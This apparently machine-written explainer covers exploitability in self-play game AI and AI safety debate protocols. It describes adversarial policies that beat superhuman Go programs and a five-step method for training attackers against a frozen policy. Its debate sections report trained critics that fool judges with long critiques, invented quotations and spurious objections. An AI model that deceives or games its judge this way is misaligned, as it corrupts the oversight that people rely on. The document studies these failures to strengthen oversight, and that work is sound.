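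Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The match was also an informal test of exploitability, because Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra \$100 for each win. He didn't find a weakness he could reliably exploit, but he had only 20 games.

### Measuring the gap in smaller games

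Researchers can calculate the gap exactly in games that are much smaller than Stratego but still large enough to need a network. For *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues wrote fast code to do this for five games with 6 to 27 million decision points each. One is a version of liar's dice. The other four are three-by-three versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

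They wanted to test a common belief about policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. The most popular is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how far the policy can move in each update. Many researchers thought that such methods would circle in games with hidden information and that only algorithms designed for games would work. Rudolph and colleagues compared three policy-gradient methods, including PPO and a neural version of magnetic mirror descent, with four specialized ones:

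- R-NaD, the algorithm behind DeepNash.
- Neural fictitious self-play, the method of Heinrich and Silver.
- PSRO, which keeps a growing list of policies and trains each new one against a mixture of the others.
- ESCHER, a neural form of counterfactual regret minimization.

They tried 50 settings of each algorithm in each game, then ran the best five again with 10 new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. The policy-gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the specialized algorithms beat them. R-NaD and neural fictitious self-play came close in some games. In the four board games, about 90% of the PSRO settings ended with a gap above 0.72, where 1 is the maximum.

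Regularization strength mattered a great deal. On average, the policy-gradient methods did best when the weight of their entropy bonus, which plays the role of $\tau$, was between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default, so earlier comparisons may have shown mostly that PPO circles when regularized too little.

Even the good policies were far from equilibrium. Magnetic mirror descent reached an approximate gap of 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex. A gap of 0.20 means that a perfect opponent who alternates between the two roles would win 60% of games. A tabular solver, which stores separate probabilities for every decision point and can't be used in larger games, reached gaps hundreds of times smaller in the same two games, at 0.0004 and 0.001.

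Rudolph and colleagues warn against reading too much into the ranking. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only one version of each specialized approach, and they tuned algorithms they expected to lose. Preliminary experiments also suggested that all the methods would keep improving after 10 million steps.

Several papers from 2026 report further gains. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes how the learner estimates the value of its moves, and reports gaps more than 15% lower than those of four policy-gradient baselines, for about 5% more computation. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, change the reference instead. An entropy bonus pulls the policy toward all actions equally, including useless ones. Their version of PPO pulls it toward a moving average of its own past weights,

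$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\alpha\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The reference then stops supporting useless actions soon after the policy does.

The difference was largest in games where most behaviour is useless. In one, a player had to walk across a grid to choose rock, paper or scissors, and forfeited if it didn't arrive in time. The moving reference reduced the gap within 2 million steps, while PPO with a linearly decreasing entropy bonus made no progress for about 7 million.

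However, the current policy kept circling near the equilibrium, and the averaged network usually had a smaller gap. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) also found that a moving average of the weights was consistently the stronger policy to deploy. Their program beat the two best human players of this real-time strategy game 189–67 and 32–18. Averaging weights still has no guarantee, for the reasons given earlier, but these results suggest it works well within a single training run.

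Careful tuning can remove much of a new method's apparent advantage. *GARIP* (2026) also uses a running average as the reference. With default settings in Leduc poker, its exploitability was 0.074, compared with 0.23 for R-NaD and 0.55 for magnetic mirror descent, but the methods tied when each used its own best settings.

Existing theory does not yet account for these experiments. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof of best-iterate convergence for a policy-gradient method in imperfect-information zero-sum games. The proof guarantees that some policy during training comes close to a regularized equilibrium, but not that the last one does.

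### Language models in a preference game

Developers usually fine-tune language models with a reward model that gives each response a score. Scores can't represent preferences that go in a circle, as when most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the scores with the kind of preference game described earlier. The payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer one player's response to the other's.

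The two players have the same options and their chances of being preferred add up to one, so the game's value is 0.5. One model can play both roles, and at equilibrium no other policy's responses are preferred to the model's more than half the time.

As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the usual algorithms regularize the preference game toward a reference model and aim for the equilibrium of the regularized game. This equilibrium can be far from that of the original game.

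Suppose there are only two possible responses. Annotators prefer the better one 60% of the time, but the reference model writes it only 1% of the time. The equilibrium of the original game is always to write the better response. In the regularized game, the probability $p$ of writing it satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{0.1/\tau}.$$

| $\tau$ | Probability of the better response | Gap in the original game |
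|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.001 |

With $\tau=0.1$, a fully converged model still writes the worse response 97% of the time. Some of this bias toward the reference model may be deliberate, because the reference model writes fluent text and a learned preference model is less reliable on text unlike its training data. But a proof of convergence to the regularized equilibrium doesn't show that the model is hard to beat in the original game.

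*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) applies magnetic mirror descent to this problem so that developers don't have to store and average old models. Like magnetic mirror descent, it converges linearly to the regularized equilibrium, so reaching the original game's equilibrium would still require shrinking $\tau$ or moving the reference. Later methods use other techniques from the theory, including optimism and extragradient steps. Chen and colleagues avoid the penalty, but only under the strong assumption described earlier.

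These convergence proofs assume that the policy is a table with a separate probability for each response and that expected preferences are known exactly. A language model is instead trained on sampled comparisons, and an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. The theorems are therefore a reason to try an algorithm, but they don't show how exploitable the trained model is.

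Experiments on language models don't usually answer that question either, because they tend to measure win rates against the reference model or a few rivals. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time. A model that always writes A would beat a baseline that always writes B 90% of the time, but would lose just as often to a model that always writes C. The developer would have to search for that opponent, as Nan and colleagues do during training by using a second policy.

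### Training an opponent against the frozen policy

A frozen opponent is part of the environment, so finding a best response to it is a single-player learning problem. In large games, developers can't solve that problem exactly, but they can train an attacker and measure how well it does against the frozen opponent. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues built attackers that combine reinforcement learning with search. In small games, the attackers' results converged to the exact exploitability. In larger games, the attackers learned to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for Go and chess.

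A basic test has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy exactly as users will meet it, including any search, filters or random choice of checkpoint.
2. Train a new opponent whose only goal is to beat it.
3. Freeze the opponent too, and play a fresh set of games.
4. Subtract the value of the game from the opponent's win rate.
5. Repeat with other learning algorithms, starting points and training budgets.

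If $v$ is the value of the game and $\hat\nu$ is the trained attacker, then

$$\mathrm{EG}(\mu,\nu)\ \ge\ \max_{\nu'}L(\mu,\nu')-v\ \ge\ L(\mu,\hat\nu)-v.$$

The middle expression is the one-sided gain, which is how much a perfect attacker could win beyond the value of the game. The trained attacker may be worse than a perfect one, so its result is only a lower bound on this gain.

Suppose an attacker wins 620 of 1,000 games and the value is 0.5. The estimated gain is $0.62-0.5=0.12$. Its standard error is

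$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{1000}}\approx0.015,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about $0.12\pm0.03$. The policy's true weakness is therefore probably at least 0.09, but it could be far greater than 0.15, because the interval covers only the luck in these 1,000 games. It says nothing about how much better another attacker would do.

The game's value isn't always 0.5. In abrupt dark Hex, the player who moves first wins about 69% of games at equilibrium, so a first-moving attacker who wins 62% hasn't exposed a weakness in its opponent. A developer who doesn't know the value can attack both roles instead. Suppose one attacker raises the expected loss to 0.62 against $\mu$, and another lowers it to 0.45 against $\nu$. The gap is then at least $0.62-0.45=0.17$, apart from sampling error. If the same model can play both roles, switching its side halfway through the test makes the value exactly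 0.5.

Choosing the best of several attackers by their test results tends to overstate its win rate. If ten attackers each have a true win rate of 50% and each play 1,000 games, the highest observed win rate will average about 52.4%. The developer should therefore measure the chosen attacker again in new games.

*NashDreamer* (2026) trained ten PPO attackers against each policy in the card game Goofspiel and a small version of Battleship. The strongest attacker's result gave a tighter bound on exploitability than the average over all ten, but the same method was least exploitable by both measures.

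The tests also compared the attackers with the frozen policy's own training partner. A perfect attacker would do at least as well, because it could copy the partner. In Goofspiel, the attackers' average result against one method was worse than the partner's in two of the method's ten training runs, so the attackers' budget was too small.

Playing checkpoints against each other, as Kenton and colleagues did, is a test that takes less computation and can detect circling. The developer plays every saved version of one player against every saved version of the other. In the four-round cycle described at the beginning, the minimizing player's first checkpoint loses every game to its opponent's first two checkpoints and wins every game against the last two. Its second and third checkpoints have the opposite results. If training makes steady progress, later checkpoints should do at least as well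 as earlier ones against nearly all opponents.

But if all the checkpoints have the same weakness, none of them will have learned to exploit it, so the matches will not reveal it.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to an attacker

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of it and won more than 97% of games when KataGo played at superhuman strength. If the attacker plays each colour half the time, the game's value is 0.5, so a 97% win rate means a one-sided gain of at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

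The attackers win by leading KataGo into positions that it misjudges badly, rather than by playing Go well. In these positions, a group of KataGo's stones typically forms a ring, and KataGo then makes a serious blunder. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help and could consistently beat superhuman programs.

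This is the clearest evidence that a strong final policy can be highly exploitable. KataGo had trained through self-play against opponents that played Go well, and those opponents were unlikely to steer toward the strange positions that the attack needs. Matches against other top programs would not have revealed the problem either, since those programs had it too. Go has no hidden information, so neither bluffing nor the need to randomize explains the failure.

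KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the versions trained this way still had the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

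A developer who fixes a weakness therefore has to retest with new attackers. A drop in the old attacker's win rate from 97% to 5% shows only that the old attack has stopped working.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Suppose a new attacker wins 500 of 1,000 games when the value is 0.5. This puts that attacker's gain below about 0.03, but a better attacker might still win almost every game. The result therefore doesn't give an upper bound on the gap, and adding more games to the final match wouldn't change that.

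Attackers often fail because they never happen to play the winning moves. Suppose beating the policy takes five particular moves in a row, an untrained attacker has a 1-in-20 chance of choosing each one, and partial success earns no reward. The attacker will play the full sequence about once in 3.2 million games, so if it trains for a million games, it has only about a 27% chance of playing the sequence even once. In the rock-paper-scissors game on a grid, ordinary PPO needed about 7 million steps to make any progress, so an attacker trained the same way for 5 million steps might have failed even against a very weak policy.

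An attacker can also have the same blind spots as the policy it is testing, especially if it starts from the same weights or learns from the same kind of self-play. This is a reason to vary the attacker's training method as well as its random seed. Giving the attacker more information, such as the frozen policy's action probabilities, may also help.

Developers can estimate how strongly a failed attack suggests that a policy is safe by testing the attacker on a policy with a known flaw. They could train a copy of the policy to lose whenever its opponent makes a certain unusual sequence of moves, then run the same attack with the same budget. If the attacker doesn't find the planted flaw, its failure against the real policy is weak evidence of safety. If it does, the attack can find flaws that are about as hard to detect as the planted one, though the real policy may still have flaws that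 are harder to find.

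## What a deployed debater inherits from an equilibrium guarantee

Attacks on a frozen policy can only give a lower bound on its exploitability gap. Suppose a developer has instead proved an upper bound, that the gap of the final debaters is at most $\varepsilon$. Alice answers the question and is the minimizing player, with policy $\mu$. Bob is the critic and the maximizing player, with policy $\nu$. Let $L$ be the probability that Alice loses the debate, and let $v$ be the value of the game, which is her expected loss at equilibrium.

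The gap is at least as large as the one-sided gain, so no opponent can raise Alice's loss more than $\varepsilon$ above $v$:

$$\max_{\nu'}L(\mu,\nu')\le v+\varepsilon.$$

So if $v=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, Alice loses at most 31% of debates against any opponent, and she may lose fewer against a weak one. The bound applies to the average over questions, and only for the judge, rules and question distribution that define $L$.

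The guarantee holds even if Alice plays badly in positions that never come up at equilibrium. The gap takes the maximum over all opponents, including those who steer toward such positions, so if steering there pushed her loss above $v+\varepsilon$, the gap would be larger than $\varepsilon$. At worst, she fails to exploit her opponent's mistakes. Suppose Bob makes an objection that a competent reply would always defeat. If Alice replies poorly and still loses 30% of these debates, Bob has gained nothing over equilibrium play, so the gap can be zero. Path convergence and accurate imitation of equilibrium play don't give this protection.

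### What a small gap can hide

A small gap doesn't mean that the policy resembles an equilibrium policy. Suppose Alice can give the right answer (first row) or a wrong one (second row), Bob has two possible critiques, and the loss matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.50\\0.51&0.51\end{pmatrix}.$$

At equilibrium, Alice always gives the right answer. If she always gives the wrong one, the gap is only 0.01, even though her policy is as far from the equilibrium policy as possible.

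An average over questions can also hide failures. Both debaters see the question $x$ before they act, so a best response can treat each question separately. The overall gap is therefore the average of the gaps on individual questions, none of which is negative. If a share $p$ of questions have a gap of at least $u$, they alone contribute at least $pu$ to the average, so

$$p\le\frac{\varepsilon}{u}.$$

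With an average gap of 0.01, up to 5% of questions can have a gap of 0.2 or more. The limit is reached when the gap is 0.2 on 5% of questions and zero on the rest. The same average also allows a gap of 1, the largest possible, on 1% of questions.

### When a small gap implies correct answers

Buhl and colleagues hope that training will bring the debaters toward equilibrium "and therefore towards honesty". The step from equilibrium to honesty needs a separate argument, because an equilibrium policy gives a persuasive wrong answer if the judge prefers it. For honesty to follow, the rules and the judge have to penalize wrong answers.

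Suppose that whenever Alice answers wrongly, some opponent can make her lose with a probability at least $\Delta$ above the question's value. If she is wrong on a share $w$ of questions, the best opponent raises her loss to at least $v+w\Delta$. The gap bound limits that loss to $v+\varepsilon$, so

$$w\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}.$$

In the example above, $\Delta$ is 0.01, so a gap of 0.01 allows Alice to be wrong every time. If $\Delta$ were 1, the same gap would allow wrong answers on at most 1% of questions. Debate theorists try to design rules that make $\Delta$ large, or at least positive, for hard questions.

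### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers questions that a long procedure can answer, where some steps need human judgement. Alice writes out the whole procedure, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If human judgement is consistent, the honest debater wins every time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and does only slightly more work than the procedure itself requires. A right answer then never loses and a wrong one always loses to an honest Bob, so $\Delta=1$.

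When human judgements vary at random, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. This makes $\Delta$ at least 1/5, so a gap of 0.01 allows wrong answers on at most 5% of questions. The theorem assumes that if the probability of each judgement changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than $K$ times that amount.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but it does grow like $K^2$. For $K=1$, the published protocol takes about 20 million judgements to check one disputed step. (A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.)

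The guarantee also rests on two other strong assumptions, that humans can check the complete argument given enough time and that the debaters predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) leave open what happens if the judge is wrong about some questions. Their theorems compare an honest strategy with every possible opponent. They don't cover approximate equilibria, which need the margin argument above, and they don't show that self-play will find the honest strategy.

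### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out the whole argument is often impractical, so in recursive debate Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob picks one to challenge. This allows obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that there is a flaw but neither can find it. For example, Alice could claim that a large number is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. A quick test may show Bob that the number isn't prime, but he would have to factor it to find the false subclaim.

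Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob express uncertainty instead:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
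4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues on it with higher stakes.
5. At the last level, human judgement settles the remaining claim.

The guarantee requires a stable argument, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $e$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho e$. The stakes grow by the same factor $\rho$ at each level. Alice must also know the answers to her subclaims. If she can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, she may lose.

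The theorem concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a policy first and Bob then responds to it. Suppose there are $h$ levels, neither debater can improve by more than $\kappa/\rho^{h+1}$, and the assumptions about stability and Alice's knowledge hold on all but a fraction $\kappa/\rho^{h+1}$ of questions. Then Alice is right on more than a fraction $1-5\kappa$ of questions. The proof depends only on the payoff Alice can guarantee against the best Bob, so a bound of the same size on the exploitability gap would also suffice if it covers the same classes of debaters.

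That bound has to be very small. With $\rho=4$, five levels and $\kappa=0.01$, Alice is right on more than 95% of questions only if the approximation error is below $0.01/4^6$, or about 0.0000024. An honest Alice can secure a payoff of only about $1/4^6=0.00024$ per debate, and Bob can keep the payoff of an Alice who is always wrong close to zero. A gap of 0.01 is larger than the difference between these payoffs, so it guarantees nothing about her answers. Ignoring constants, a gap that shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$ would take about $1.7\times10^{11}$ rounds to reach the required size, and one that shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$ would take about $3\times10^{22}$.

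Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. In the proof, he can call her policy a number of times that scales with the inverse square of the required accuracy and with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per level. The second factor is 512 for three subclaims and 134 million for nine.

For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to a best response. They don't prove that this procedure converges. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly.

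### A guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of stable problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

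For example, Alice might argue that most of 99 published studies support a conclusion by naming 66 that do. If most of the studies don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 subclaims are false. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim at random, even if he can't judge any of the studies. If Alice instead claims that exactly 50 studies support the conclusion, one error would overturn her majority, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

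Alice always wins if she is honest and has a stable argument. If her original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least $\rho^{-h}$, whatever she does. The guarantee holds on every question, not just on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that for each dishonest Alice, some Bob can respond to her.

In a single debate with $\rho=4$ and five levels, the margin is still only $1/1{,}024$. But the developer can repeat the debate and reject Alice's answer if she loses even once. In 5,000 repetitions, a wrong answer loses at least once with probability 99.2%, while a right answer with a stable argument never loses. A gap of 0.01 in the repeated game would then limit wrong answers to about 1% of questions. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions needs at least order $\rho^h$ human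 judgements. They expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, but report no training experiments.

### When debaters have to learn what the judge accepts

Honest strategies exist in these protocols, but a learner has to find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's rule and see one verdict per question. It proves that the number of Alice's wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Bob's regret counts only the debates he lost but could have won, so it differs from the usual regret, which compares a learner's results with those of a fixed action.

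The proof is short. If no reply can defeat Alice's answer and argument, her answer is right. Wrong answers therefore occur only in rounds where Bob has a winning reply. In each of those rounds, either Alice loses, which adds to her regret, or Bob loses a debate he could have won, which adds to his.

Minimizing worst-case losses instead of regret can fail badly. A perfect Alice would win every debate, so all of Bob's policies have the same worst-case loss, including the policy of always giving the reply that supports Alice's answer. In a small example, this policy lets Alice settle on a wrong answer in a quarter of runs and repeat it forever. Her win rate in those runs is a steady 100%, but the exploitability gap is 1 because Bob could win every round by changing his reply. A best-response test would therefore reveal the problem.

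In another example, even opposed debaters with the best worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues also show that learning can magnify a judge's errors. For any number $m$, there is a problem that cooperating debaters can learn with $m$ mistakes if the judge is perfect, but on which $k$ wrong verdicts can cause on the order of $km$ mistakes.

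### What training experiments have measured

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models to debate questions about long texts. Judges answered more accurately when the debaters had trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, did not improve judges' accuracy. The debaters defended assigned answers, which were wrong half the time, so this training did not produce a policy for answering questions that could be deployed. The main result compares judge accuracy using the trained models themselves rather than an average of past policies, and judge accuracy does not measure exploitability.

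Kenton and colleagues trained an answering policy and evaluated its current weights throughout training. At its best checkpoint, debate reached 74.7% accuracy on held-out problems, compared with 72.6% for training against the judge alone and 77.3% for training on the true answers. A developer without an answer key could not identify the best checkpoint and would have to deploy a late one. The paper's main text does not report training a new attacker against a frozen policy.

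Some of the results suggest that Alice earns more reward for right answers than for wrong ones in this game. When she was instructed to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy rose to about the same peak as without it. Other results suggest that this advantage is limited. Bob easily learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. If Bob can see an error but can't convince the judge of it, he does little to reduce Alice's reward for a wrong answer.

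Without a word limit, Bob won on almost every problem by writing long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for length. When the judge was weaker, he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. In game-theoretic terms, a Bob who fools the judge is a strong player. The gap can be zero even when Bob behaves this way, and training closer to equilibrium could make the behaviour worse.

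Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar 2026 experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B debaters on mathematics. The answering model became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Neither of these reported results measures the gap.

Two other projects from 2026 tested debate without training a policy, so neither has a last policy to assess for convergence. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* imitates self-play by generating several proposals and critiques and selecting the ones that do best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic helped little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

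### Is equilibrium necessary?

Perhaps a developer doesn't need to train debaters to near equilibrium if stronger debaters reliably make the judge more accurate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reports that debate was the only method tested that showed this relationship significantly. If the trend continues, each improvement in debating skill is useful in itself, and training can stop long before the gap to equilibrium is small. Kenton and colleagues' results also support this view, since accuracy improved without a proof of convergence.

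However, the trend may not continue. Arcadia Alignment worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate. Without a word limit, for example, more training made the critic Bob better at winning and worse at informing the judge.

Judge accuracy is also the wrong measure if the developer will deploy only Alice. If 40 of Alice's 100 answers are wrong and the judge rejects exactly those 40, the judge is perfectly accurate, but a user who sees Alice's answers without the judge still gets the 40 wrong ones. Arcadia Alignment therefore measures the accuracy of Alice's proposed answers.

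If that accuracy is high on a representative set of questions with known answers, it is better evidence than a small gap with an unknown margin. The case for equilibrium is stronger when there is no answer key or when opponents will look for weaknesses, because average accuracy can be high even if the debater fails on a rare question or argument.

### Changes between training and deployment

The bound on Alice's losses depends on the whole game, while the bound on her wrong answers depends only on her answers and the questions. The table assumes that both bounds held at the end of training.

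| Change | Bound on losses | Bound on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different or frozen opponent | Holds | Holds |
| No opponent | No longer applies | Holds if Alice's prompt stays the same |
| Different judge | Void unless the verdicts are similar | Holds |
| Different questions | Void unless the mix is similar | Void unless the mix is similar |
| Different sampling temperature | Void unless the policy barely changes | Void unless the answers barely change |
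| Best of $n$ answers | Up to $n$ times the old bound | Up to $n$ times the old bound |

Freezing Bob after training is harmless, because the bound on losses covers every opponent. But in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a critic frozen during training did no better than training with no critic.

If Alice answers before Bob speaks, removing him doesn't change her answers. But removing mention of a critic from her prompt might change them, and then neither bound applies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) propose keeping Bob at deployment and removing only the human judge. Users would then trust Alice's answer unless Bob pointed out a flaw. This works only if Bob stays silent when the answer is right. Kenton and colleagues' Bob rarely conceded by the end of training, so this rule would reject most of Alice's correct answers.

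A new judge changes the payoffs. If the probability of each verdict changes by at most $\beta$ on every transcript, the largest and smallest losses in the definition of the gap each change by at most $\beta$, so the gap rises by at most $2\beta$. With $\beta=0.05$, a gap of 0.01 could grow to as much as 0.11. Replacing an AI judge with a person may change the verdicts far more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that the two kinds of judge respond differently to the same method. Changing the judge doesn't change Alice's existing answers, but any further training would follow the new judge's preferences.

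If the mix of questions changes, both bounds on the excess grow in proportion to how much more common the difficult questions become. If no question is more than 10 times as common as in training, an average gap of 0.01 can rise to at most 0.1. This limit doesn't apply to questions that never appeared in training, or to users who deliberately choose questions on which Alice fails.

Lowering a language model's sampling temperature makes likely tokens more likely, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely one. In the two-action game from the earlier sections, a minimizing player who uses its actions with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 has a gap of 0.01 against a uniform opponent. At temperature zero, it always plays the first action and the gap rises to 0.5. Small changes to each token's choice can also add up over a long text. If a new temperature changes each choice at most 0.1% of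 the time, a 500-token text may differ in up to 39% of debates.

In best-of-$n$ selection, Alice writes $n$ answers and a scoring model picks one. An answer with probability $p$ appears at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is at most $np$. If the scoring model always prefers a certain kind of misleading answer, and Alice writes one 1% of the time, best-of-100 selection returns a misleading answer about 63% of the time. Selection can also improve accuracy if the scoring model is good, but the equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover the scoring model. A developer who plans to use best-of-$n$ or a different temperature should therefore measure the gap after applying it.
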